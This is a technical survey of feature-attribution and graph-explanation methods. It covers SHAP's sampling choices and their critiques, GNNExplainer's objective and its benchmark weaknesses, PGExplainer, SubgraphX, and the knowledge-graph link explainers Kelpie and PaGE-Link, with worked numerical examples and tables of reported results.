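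Deep SHAP, designed for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. Suppose a ReLU unit's input rises from −1 at the reference to 3, so its output rises from 0 to 3. The ratio of output change to input change is 3/4, so a feature responsible for 2 of the input's rise of 4 is credited with 1.5 of the output change. Deep SHAP computes such ratios from the Shapley values of small components, such as a unit that takes a maximum, and multiplies them from layer to layer. This is fast but only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network, because it combines the components as if they were linear.

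### Interaction values

In the first example, A adds 4 on its own and B adds 2, but together they add 12. The remaining 6 comes from their interaction. Shapley values split it equally, so A gets 4 + 3 = 7 and B gets 2 + 3 = 5. A reader who sees only 7 and 5 can't tell that half of the prediction's difference from the average required both features.

SHAP values can hide almost everything about a model. Kumar and colleagues consider a score that is the product of independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the score, even if one value is 10 and another is 0.1. With two features, neither has an effect on its own, and the whole score is an interaction.

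The *shapiq* package (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) reports interactions separately. For the first example, it would return 4 for A, 2 for B and 6 for the pair. A positive interaction means the features add more together than separately, as latitude and longitude do when a house's price depends on its exact location, and a negative one means they overlap. The user sets the maximum group size, and the attributions for all groups up to that size still add up to the difference from the average. If there are more features than that limit, the effects of larger groups can be assigned to smaller ones by several rules, so two packages can return different interaction values without either being wrong.

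The output also grows quickly, since 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many to read. Interactions are harder to estimate, too. ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), fits trees to a sample of scores and computes the interactions from those trees. In the paper's tests, a regression method in the style of Kernel SHAP did better than ProxySHAP only when it could evaluate v many more times.

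### Two columns with the same information

The main dispute about SHAP is how to fill in absent features when features are correlated. Independent sampling, which papers usually call interventional, takes the absent values from background rows regardless of the present values. Conditional sampling, also called observational, uses only values that fit the present ones. If a person's height is present at 1.95 metres and their weight is absent, independent sampling may fill in 45 kilograms, while conditional sampling would choose among the weights of tall people.

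Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ must add up to the difference, 0.5.

| Features present | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
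| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

With conditional sampling, knowing x₂ reveals x₁ and therefore the score, so x₂ gets half the credit although the model never reads it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional sampling, but Kernel SHAP approximates it with independent sampling, which is much easier. The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that independent sampling should replace conditional sampling in the definition. In their view, an explanation should describe how the score changes when someone changes an input of the program. Changing x₂ does not change the score, so x₂ should get zero. This argument needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world, because it concerns only how the program's inputs affect its output. They also point out that if independent sampling takes all the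 absent features from the same background row, it preserves the correlations among them and breaks only their correlations with the features that are present.

Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical problem with conditional sampling. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but conditional sampling gave attributions to the other seven as well. When measurements are so precise that no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, any one value identifies the patient and the score, so all ten features get the same attribution. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

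Kumar and colleagues show that, under conditional sampling, adding a redundant column can also change the attributions of other features. In the example at the start of this section, A got 7 and B got 5. If we add a feature C that is a copy of B, the Shapley values become 8 for A and 2 each for B and C. A's value rises by 1, and B and C together total less than B did alone, even though C adds no new information.

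Critics object to independent sampling because it creates impossible rows. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two, where almost every sampled row breaks this rule. The model's behaviour on such rows can distort the explanation of an ordinary one. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real rows but not on artificial ones. Sarpong and Commey report that the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional sampling for risk management because independent sampling can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

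### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues for using independent sampling to describe the model and conditional sampling to describe the data as seen through the model.

Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers on the lending site LendingClub will default. For each applicant, they set the features with the highest attributions to their averages, one after another, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when the attributions came from independent sampling. But this result was close to guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. Independent sampling then gives each feature an attribution equal to its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly how much the log-odds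 fall when the feature is set to its average.

For the second example, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they ranked genes by mean absolute attribution, conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 than independent sampling did, because it also assigned attribution to the dropped genes. Independent sampling recovered more of the 40 after they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A researcher looking for causes can therefore change the model instead of the sampling.

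They also used clinical survey data on 25,535 Americans to test how much credit goes to a feature that a model doesn't use. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Independent sampling gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional sampling gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest using this effect to detect hidden bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive characteristic through other columns.

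Sundararajan and Najmi see the same behaviour as a danger in fairness audits, because an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses a column. Both views are right, and the two kinds of sampling suit different audits. Independent sampling can show whether the model uses the ethnicity column, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model's scores carry information about ethnicity needs conditional sampling or, more simply, a direct test of the correlation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes SHAP values both ways for a fairness check on four prediction tasks from US census data.

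Independent sampling is the better default for most explanations of a model, as long as the user checks for strongly correlated features. When two columns are nearly identical, treating them as one feature removes most of the difference between the results of the two kinds of sampling. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the pair gets 0.5 under either kind.

You can't always tell from the software's name whether it uses independent or conditional sampling. Kernel SHAP and background SHAP sample independently. Path-dependent Tree SHAP approximates conditional sampling, but columns the trees don't use still get a contribution of zero because the trees hold no information about them.

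### Can an irrelevant feature get more credit than a relevant one?

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise an objection that doesn't depend on correlations between features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They conclude that the whole approach is flawed because Shapley values can give a relevant feature less credit than an irrelevant one.

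The version published in 2024, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives the example of a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. For honours students it always predicts 1. For the others it predicts 7 for arts students from cities, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for everyone else. The example explains the prediction for an honours student from a city who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees a prediction of 1. Yet if all combinations of features are equally common, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, +0.08 for living in a city and −0.5 for studying science.

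Honours status gets a value of zero because its effects cancel out when weighted by the share of feature orders in which each occurs. It lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known, and from 1.67 to 1 if the student is known to come from a city. But for a science student, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. If the tree predicted 3 and 2 for the two groups of arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would get +0.28, the largest value of the three features, although the predictions for honours students would stay the same.

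One reply is that the two approaches explain different things. Kumar and colleagues, themselves critics of SHAP, read its values as explaining why a prediction differs from the average. The student's prediction is below average, and her subject explains that better than her honours status does. Explaining that difference is not the same as identifying what guarantees the prediction. This is a defence of SHAP's arithmetic, but a user who reads a zero as "this feature made no difference" will still be wrong.

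Another reply is to choose a better score. Someone who wants to know why the tree predicted exactly 1 can compute SHAP values for a score that is 1 when the prediction is 1 and 0 otherwise. Honours status then gets 0.5 and the other two features get 0, which agrees with Marques-Silva and Huang.

This doesn't always work, though. They also examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features, where the score is already 0 or 1. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and across all functions and inputs, this happened in about 10% of cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in 0.2%. These functions aren't a sample of trained models, so the percentages don't estimate how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

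Marques-Silva has since narrowed the criticism. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the average score that SHAP assigns to each set of features, not Shapley's formula. Their proposed variant, nuSHAP, keeps the formula but replaces the average with a different measure.

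## GNNExplainer: importance weights on edges and node features

GNNExplainer explains a graph neural network's prediction by giving each edge and each node feature a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of it to keep. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing the weights so that the network still makes the same prediction from as little of the graph as possible.

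### Messages between neighbours

In each layer, a graph neural network updates every node in three steps. It computes a message for each pair of neighbours from their current representations, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and computes the node's new representation from the combined message and the old representation:

mᵢⱼ = MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ), Mᵢ = AGG(all mᵢⱼ from neighbours j), new hᵢ = UPDATE(Mᵢ, hᵢ)

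Suppose four nodes A, B, C and D form a chain and hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. In each layer, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one layer A holds 1 + 2 = 3 and B holds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and after the second A holds 3 + 6 = 9. C's number has reached A through B, but D's hasn't, so changing D's number from 4 to 400 would leave A's result at 9.

A network with L layers can therefore only use what lies within L steps of a node, which Ying and colleagues call the node's computation graph. A small exception is that some networks scale each message by the number of neighbours its sender has, so the number of edges leaving the outermost nodes can matter too. GNNExplainer only needs weights for the computation graph, which had fewer than 100 nodes in the original experiments.

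### From a search over subgraphs to weights

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph S, taken together with its node features, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. H(Y) doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find a small subgraph that makes the entropy of the network's prediction as low as possible. A subgraph that led the network to predict a different class with high probability would also do well on this objective, because low entropy doesn't require agreement with the original prediction.

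A graph usually has too many subgraphs to try them all. Ying and colleagues instead give each edge its own probability of being in the subgraph and look for the probabilities that give the lowest average entropy. They run the network once, on a graph whose edges are weighted by these probabilities, to avoid drawing many random subgraphs.

They justify this last step with Jensen's inequality, which requires the entropy to be a convex function of the edge weights. In neural networks it isn't. For example, a message might have no effect until it exceeds half its normal strength. An edge with weight 0.5 would then do nothing, but including the whole edge in half of the subgraphs would restore the prediction half the time. Even with convexity, the entropy from the single run would be a lower bound on the average entropy, not the upper bound that the paper states, so a low value wouldn't guarantee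 a low average. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that convexity fails but say that, in their experience, the procedure usually finds good explanations anyway.

### The loss in practice

The working version replaces entropy with the probability of the class y that the network originally predicted, which also removes the problem of certainty about the wrong class. Each edge e has a trainable number Mₑ, and the sigmoid function σ(M) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ) squeezes it into a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then minimizes

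−log P(y | edge weights σ(M)) + λ₁ · Σₑ σ(Mₑ) + λ₂ · (average of h(σ(Mₑ)) over the edges)

The first term grows when the network becomes less sure of y, and the second penalizes every edge kept. The third uses h(m) = −m · log m − (1 − m) · log(1 − m), which is largest at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1. The network itself stays fixed. Ying and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any message-passing network, but it still needs gradients.

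Node features get a mask F with similar penalties. Multiplying a feature by its weight would amount to using a baseline of zero. Ying and colleagues instead blend each value x with a random value Z from the data:

blended value = Z + (x − Z) · F

A weight of 1 keeps the original value and a weight of 0 replaces it. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, skips the replacement and only multiplies features by their weights, according to the library's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*. It therefore can't mark an atom's charge of 0 as important, even if the network relies on it.

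The library sets λ₁ to 0.005 and λ₂ to 1 and trains for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Its optimizer, Adam, usually changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Since each Mₑ starts close to 0, it normally ends between −1 and 1, which gives a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. Getting weights near 0 or 1 requires longer training or a higher learning rate.

### The raw output

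The edge mask has one number per edge. In PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain*, the node mask can have one number per node, one per feature shared across all nodes, or one for each feature of each node. For example, a molecule might have four atoms, three bonds and five attributes per atom. Graph libraries usually store a bond as two edges, one in each direction, so the edge mask has six numbers. The node mask has 4, 5 or 20.

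The subgraph shown in papers comes from thresholding the weights. The library can keep a fixed number of the largest weights or all weights above a cut-off. Without a threshold, its subgraph-extraction function removes only weights of exactly zero, a value that a sigmoid never reaches. Ying and colleagues looked for the highest threshold that left a subgraph of at least a chosen size, then kept the connected part containing the explained node.

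The weights have no sign. An edge that counts against the predicted class gets a weight near 0 because removing it raises that class's probability. An edge with no effect also gets a weight near 0 because the method penalizes large weights. The weights don't add up to the score or to any difference between scores, and a weight of 0.8 doesn't mean that an edge contributed twice as much as one with 0.4.

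### Two edges and a size penalty

Suppose a prediction depends on two edges with weights a and b, and keeping a whole edge costs 0.1. In one network both edges are needed, and the probability of the predicted class is 0.1 + 0.8 · a · b. In another, either edge suffices, and the probability is 0.1 + 0.8 · max(a, b). Leaving out the entropy penalty, which is zero for weights of 0 and 1, the losses are:

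| Edges kept | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| One | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 2.30 | 2.30 |

If the network needs both edges, training pushes both weights towards 1. If either edge is enough, keeping only one gives the lowest loss, and which one is kept depends on the random starting values. If the weights start at *a* = 0.52 and *b* = 0.49, only *a* affects the prediction, so *a* rises while the size penalty pushes *b* towards 0. If the starting values are swapped, *b* rises and *a* falls. A reader therefore can't tell from a weight near 0 whether the edge is irrelevant or redundant.

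The entropy penalty can also keep an unnecessary edge in the explanation. With the library's defaults and 100 edges, once an edge's weight exceeds about 0.62, the entropy penalty pushes it up more strongly than the size penalty pushes it down. If the weights of two edges both pass that point before one of the edges becomes unnecessary, both edges stay.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that runs with different starting values often produced weakly correlated rankings of the same graph's edges. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled after 1,600 training steps.

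Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, seem to find the opposite, with stability scores of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for GNNExplainer's edge weights. Their measure rescales the lists of weights from two runs to length 1 and subtracts half the distance between them from 1, so it hardly reflects the order of the edges. If one run gives three edges the weights 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 and the next gives them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the ranking has reversed, yet the stability is 0.97. Anyone who uses the ranking should average several runs or at least compare them.

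### Planted houses, cycles and grids

Ying and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with planted patterns that determined the labels. One graph had 300 randomly connected nodes and 80 attached "houses" of five nodes each, plus some random extra edges. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. A second dataset joined two such graphs and added node features. The other two datasets were binary trees, one with six-node cycles attached and the other with 3 by 3 grids.

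The test treated the edges of the planted pattern as correct and checked whether they received higher weights than other edges. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives and up to 43.0% more accurate on the grids. The only alternatives were plain gradients and the attention weights of a separately trained network. Attention weights are a weak baseline because they are the same for every node's prediction, even though an edge may matter for one node and not for another. Ying and colleagues also set the size of the explanation to the true size of the pattern, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

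The GNNExplainer paper gives examples from two real datasets. One contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to cause mutations. The other contains 2,000 Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. For question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which fits a few experts answering most of the questions. For discussion threads, the explanations looked more like trees. These patterns make sense, but that doesn't establish that the network used them.

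GNNExplainer can also summarize a class. It picks the node whose representation is closest to the class average, aligns other nodes' explanations with that node's explanation, and takes the median weight of each edge. For the molecules that cause mutations, the summary contained the NO₂ group.

### Why a planted pattern can be the wrong answer

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, point out that a network can solve a task without using the pattern that the task's designers planted. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their reasons. Suppose graphs of one class contain pattern A and graphs of the other contain pattern B. The network can learn to look only for B and use a constant bias term to predict the first class by default. An explainer that doesn't highlight A is then correct, because the network doesn't use A. A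 network may also use only part of a planted pattern. If the pattern is a house, made of a triangle on top of a square, the triangle may be enough to recognize it.

Conversely, if the pattern always lies right next to the explained node, an explainer can score well by returning the nearest neighbours without using the network. And if the network predicts badly, a poor match may be due to the network rather than the explainer.

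Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a graph generator meant to avoid these problems, as part of the GraphXAI benchmark. In their basic graph of 13,150 nodes, a node's class depends on whether it has one or two house-shaped subgraphs in its immediate neighbourhood. They kept the top 25% of each explanation and measured its intersection over union with the ground-truth explanation. They also measured unfaithfulness, which compares the network's probabilities on the full input with those on the explanation alone. It is 0 if the two match and approaches 1 as they diverge. PGExplainer and SubgraphX are two methods that came after GNNExplainer.

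| Method | Node overlap | Node unfaithfulness | Edge overlap | Edge unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |

GNNExplainer's node weights matched the houses less well than random weights did, and its edge weights were only slightly better than random. These results are much worse than the original ones. SubgraphX's edges had the highest overlap with the planted edges but were less faithful than random edges, so even here the planted edges don't seem to have mattered most to the network's predictions.

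The same conflict is sharper in the molecule datasets. When the task was to detect benzene rings, the atoms chosen by SubgraphX had an overlap of 0.371 with the rings, but its unfaithfulness of 0.513 equalled that of random atoms. Integrated Gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.182, but its overlap of 0.044 was below the 0.108 of random atoms. GNNExplainer fell between the two, with an overlap of 0.129 and an unfaithfulness of 0.444. On a reduced version of the mutation dataset, where the original examples had looked convincing, GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.031, compared with 0.044 for random atoms, and no method got above 0.085.

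### Removing the explanation, or keeping only the explanation

Fidelity measures test the network directly, so they don't need a planted answer. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) defines Fidelity+ as the change in the prediction when the explanation is removed, and Fidelity− as the change when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, points out that the whole graph is a perfectly faithful explanation, so the size of an explanation also matters.

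*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of node classification, is the source of a score that combines the two. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes this characterization score as a weighted harmonic mean:

C = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊/Fid₊ + w₋/(1 − Fid₋))

If removing the explanation changes 80% of predictions and keeping only the explanation changes 10%, then with equal weights C is 2/(1/0.8 + 1/0.9) = 0.85. Because C is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either part is low. In the example where either edge suffices, GNNExplainer keeps one edge, which preserves the prediction, so Fidelity− is 0. Removing that edge doesn't change the prediction either, because the other edge still suffices, so Fidelity+ is 0 and C is 0. GNNExplainer's loss only rewards finding edges that suffice, so the method can't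 be expected to find all the edges that must be removed to change the prediction.

"Removing" an edge is also ambiguous. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish between deleting the edge from the graph and silencing its message while leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. Suppose a node averages the messages of three neighbours, so each counts for a third. If we delete two of the edges, the remaining message counts in full, whereas if we silence two messages, it still counts for a third. In networks that simply add up messages, the two operations have the same effect.

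The comparison of the two operations covered 11 combinations of a dataset and a type of network that scales its messages. In seven of them, the same GNNExplainer ranking got measurably different fidelity scores depending on the operation, and neither operation gave consistently higher scores. PyTorch Geometric's mask is trained by silencing messages, so a test that deletes edges measures the effect of a change the mask was not trained on. A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the paper says which operation it used.

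### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer trains new weights for every prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one small network that can explain many predictions. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes how it works. The small network reads the representations that the graph network has computed for the nodes and gives each edge a number ω. During training, the edge's weight is

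e = σ((ω + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With ω = 2 and u = 0.5, the weight is 0.88 at τ = 1 and above 0.999 at τ = 0.2. The loss again rewards keeping the prediction and penalizes size. Once trained, the small network can score the edges of a new graph without another round of training, which makes PGExplainer much faster. The paper that introduced it reports up to 24.7% better accuracy in recovering the correct edges than the best earlier method on graph classification. It weights only edges, so it can't say which node features mattered.

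SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), searches directly for a subgraph. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones, and rates each candidate by its Shapley value. To save time, it considers interactions only with nodes close enough to exchange messages with the candidate. It outputs a connected group of nodes with all the edges between them, so the explanation isn't scattered and needs no threshold, but the edges aren't ranked.

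Di Mauro and colleagues compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer by deleting the same number of edges for each. In seven of the nine combinations they completed, deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often. For one set of molecules, the difference was 7 percentage points. This is compatible with SubgraphX's lead in matching planted houses. SubgraphX picks a connected group, which is more likely to resemble a house, while GNNExplainer can pick influential edges from anywhere in the graph.

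### Features and edges in a 2026 benchmark

Nerini and colleagues compared eight methods on ten tasks, with about two million explanations in total. They left out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because the benchmark was limited to open-source methods that give weights for both edges and features and support all the tasks. The main measure, pertinence, is how often removing edges or replacing features in the order of their weights hurts the prediction more than doing so in a random order. Random weights would score about 0.5, or somewhat less, because ties count as failures.

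| Task | GNNExplainer: features | GNNExplainer: edges | Input × gradient: features | Input × gradient: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Node regression | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Edge classification | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer's feature weights were good in classification, but its edge weights were close to random on every task except edge regression, where they were slightly better than random. Multiplying each input by its gradient did better throughout and took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, while GNNExplainer took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds. Integrated Gradients scored about the same as input times gradient but took longer.

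GNNExplainer trains its masks with the model's own gradients, so a lack of access to the inside of the model, which Nerini and colleagues blame for its weak results, can't be the whole reason. Short training and the random choice between interchangeable edges are more likely causes, though the benchmark didn't test either. For ranking edges, a gradient method is the better one to try first. These results count against Ying and colleagues' 2019 argument that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent and gradients can be large over tiny ranges.

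## Explaining predicted links in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a head, a relation and a tail, such as (aspirin, treats, headache). Link prediction is the task of finding missing facts. Suppose a medical graph has no edge between drug D and disease S, but it does record that D inhibits protein P, that gene G encodes P, that G is associated with S, and that D shares a side effect with drug F, which treats S. A model scores (D, treats, S) and ranks D near the top among other drugs. A pharmacologist would want to know which facts produced that ranking before spending money on D.

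Ying and colleagues described how to extend GNNExplainer to typed edges and to links, but they tested it only on node and graph classification. Each edge type gets its own mask, because several relations can join the same two nodes. For example, D might both bind P and inhibit it. The relevant part of the graph now includes the neighbourhoods of both D and S, which roughly doubles the number of edges, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *PaGE-Link* (2023). GNNExplainer's computation also about doubles. The output is a set of typed facts with weights, such as 0.7 for (D, inhibits, P) and 0.3 for (D, causes, nausea).

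### What the software returns for typed edges

PyTorch Geometric returns one edge mask for each edge type and one node mask for each node type, according to the tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. Each edge mask is labelled with its source type, relation and target type. A graph with three "drug inhibits protein" edges and two "protein associated with disease" edges gives a list of three numbers and a list of two. The node masks are separate because node types can have different features. If the graph has three drugs with five features each and four diseases with two each, masks over individual features have 15 numbers for the drugs and 8 for the diseases. To get a single ranked list of facts, the user has to merge the edge masks and look up which nodes each entry joins.

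PyTorch Geometric (PyG) added GNNExplainer support for heterogeneous graphs, which have several node or edge types, fairly recently, in version 2.7. Developers on GitHub had asked for a mask for every edge and node type. The tutorial's heterogeneous example uses Integrated Gradients and classifies nodes, though PyG's settings also allow edge-level predictions. DGL, another graph library, has its own version, *HeteroGNNExplainer*, whose documentation mentions only node and graph classification.

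### Models with and without messages

Masks work on relational graph networks, such as the relational graph convolutional network (RGCN). These networks transform each message with a matrix specific to the edge's type, so "inhibits" and "activates" can have different effects. After the last layer, a scoring rule combines the representations of the predicted link's two endpoints. A common rule, DistMult, multiplies the two representations entry by entry with a vector for the relation and adds up the products.

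Suppose D's representation is (1, 2), S's is (2, 1) and the vector for "treats" is (0.5, 1). The score is 1 · 0.5 · 2 + 2 · 1 · 1 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If removing the message from P changes D's representation to (1, 0), the score falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023) report in *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that the choice of distance used to compare node representations can also affect the quality of explanations.

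Embedding models store a vector for every entity and relation and pass no messages. TransE treats a relation as a shift, so the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector. If D is at (1, 1), "treats" is (2, 0) and S is at (3, 1), the fact (D, treats, S) fits exactly. ComplEx uses vectors of complex numbers and scores facts with a product that can give (D, treats, S) and (S, treats, D) different scores.

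In both models, the score depends only on three stored vectors. Deleting (D, inhibits, P) from the graph after training doesn't change the score, even though that fact may have influenced D's vector during training. LIME or SHAP could attribute the score to entries of the vectors, but people can't interpret those entries, as Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. Their method, Kelpie, instead searches for the training facts that led to a prediction.

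### Kelpie: which training facts the prediction needs

To explain a predicted tail, Kelpie searches for the smallest set of training facts about the head whose removal would lead the model to predict a different tail. Rossi and colleagues call this set a necessary explanation. Their running example is the prediction (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

Kelpie first ranks Obama's training facts by how close each fact's other entity is to the USA in the graph. The fact that he was president of the USA has distance 0. His birth in Honolulu has distance 1, because another fact places Honolulu in the USA. Bill Gates's support for him has distance 2, because Gates is linked to the USA through Seattle. Kelpie keeps the 20 closest facts.

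Kelpie approximates the most direct test of a fact, which is to delete it and retrain the model, because retraining for every candidate takes too long. It adds a "mimic" of Obama with a random vector and trains only that vector on his facts, keeping the rest of the model fixed. It then trains another mimic without the candidate facts. If the USA ranks first for the mimic trained on all his facts and ninth for the other, the candidate's relevance is 8. Comparing two mimics, rather than a mimic and the original, reduces the effect of random variation in training.

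Kelpie tests single facts, then pairs, and so on up to sets of four. Twenty facts form 6,195 such sets, so it begins with sets whose facts scored well individually. It ends the search at the first set whose relevance passes a threshold, usually 5, and stops testing sets of a given size early if the results keep getting worse. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) notes that this produces explanations containing several facts without an extensive search. When Rossi and colleagues tried Kernel SHAP's sampling instead, it needed hundreds of thousands of mimics per prediction, compared with dozens or hundreds for Kelpie.

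An explanation may need to include a set of facts because different facts can support the same prediction. ComplEx and similar models may still predict that Obama is American without the fact that he was president, because he also belonged to the 109th US Congress. When either of two edges is enough for a prediction, GNNExplainer tends to keep only one, while a necessary explanation has to contain both.

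Kelpie can also look for a sufficient explanation, a set of facts that would lead the model to make the same prediction for other entities. It adds the facts to mimics of randomly chosen entities and measures how far the predicted answer rises in rank, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For example, if the USA rises from 51st to 6th place for one entity, it gains 45 of a possible 50 places, or 0.9. Kelpie accepts a set of facts if the average across the entities reaches about 0.9.

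Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie's necessary explanations on three models and five datasets. For each combination, they took 100 correct predictions, deleted all the facts in their explanations and retrained the whole model. With ComplEx on YAGO3-10, a dataset of general facts, 96 of the 100 correct answers lost first place. Deleting the single facts picked by two earlier methods, Data Poisoning and Criage, displaced 81 and 5. The Criage figure suggests that retraining alone changes few predictions. A version of Kelpie limited to single facts displaced 87, so much of Kelpie's success on this dataset doesn't depend on combining facts. The gap was much larger on another dataset, FB15k, where the full version displaced 85 and the single-fact version 58.

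Kelpie did worst on FB15k-237, where it displaced 59 of ComplEx's answers. The researchers attribute this to biases that make some answers easy to predict regardless of the head's facts. For instance, if nearly everyone in a dataset is American, a model can predict "American" without using any facts about the person.

A Kelpie explanation contains only facts about one endpoint of the predicted link. For (D, treats, S), Kelpie could return (D, inhibits, P), but not the facts that connect P to S, so the reader has to work out the rest of the connection.

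### PaGE-Link: paths between the endpoints

PaGE-Link works on relational graph networks and returns whole paths, such as D – P – G – S. It first repeatedly removes nodes with too few neighbours, but always keeps the endpoints, here D and S. A node with only one neighbour can't lie on a path between them, so removing it shortens the search.

It then learns a mask for each edge type, much as GNNExplainer does, but adds a term to the loss that favours paths. At each training step, it finds the five shortest paths between the endpoints, raises the weights of their edges and lowers the others. The length of an edge into node v is

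length(e) = log(number of v's neighbours) − log(weight of e)

In PaGE-Link, a path is short if it has few edges, its edges have high weights and it avoids nodes with many neighbours. After training, the method returns the shortest paths that fit within a size limit.

In PaGE-Link, Zhang and colleagues penalize well-connected nodes because they are often uninformative. If a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies, a path through "vanilla" explains more than one through "grocery". When one two-step path runs through a node with 5 neighbours and another between the same endpoints runs through a node with 500, the second is shorter only if the product of its edge weights is more than 100 times as large. But the model may have relied on "grocery", so PaGE-Link can leave out a path that strongly affected the prediction because a person would find it uninformative.

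This preference is also built into the tests. In one, Zhang and colleagues added "likes" edges to a citation network, between authors and papers already joined by a short path without well-connected nodes. They trained an RGCN to predict the new edges and treated those paths as the correct explanations. The other test used an artificial shopping graph with similar rules. The scores measure how well each method's mask ranked the edges of the correct paths above other edges, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

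| Method | Citation network | Shopping graph |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, adapted to typed edges | 0.829 | 0.608 |
| PGExplainer, adapted to typed edges | 0.586 | 0.578 |
| PaGE-Link | 0.928 | 0.954 |

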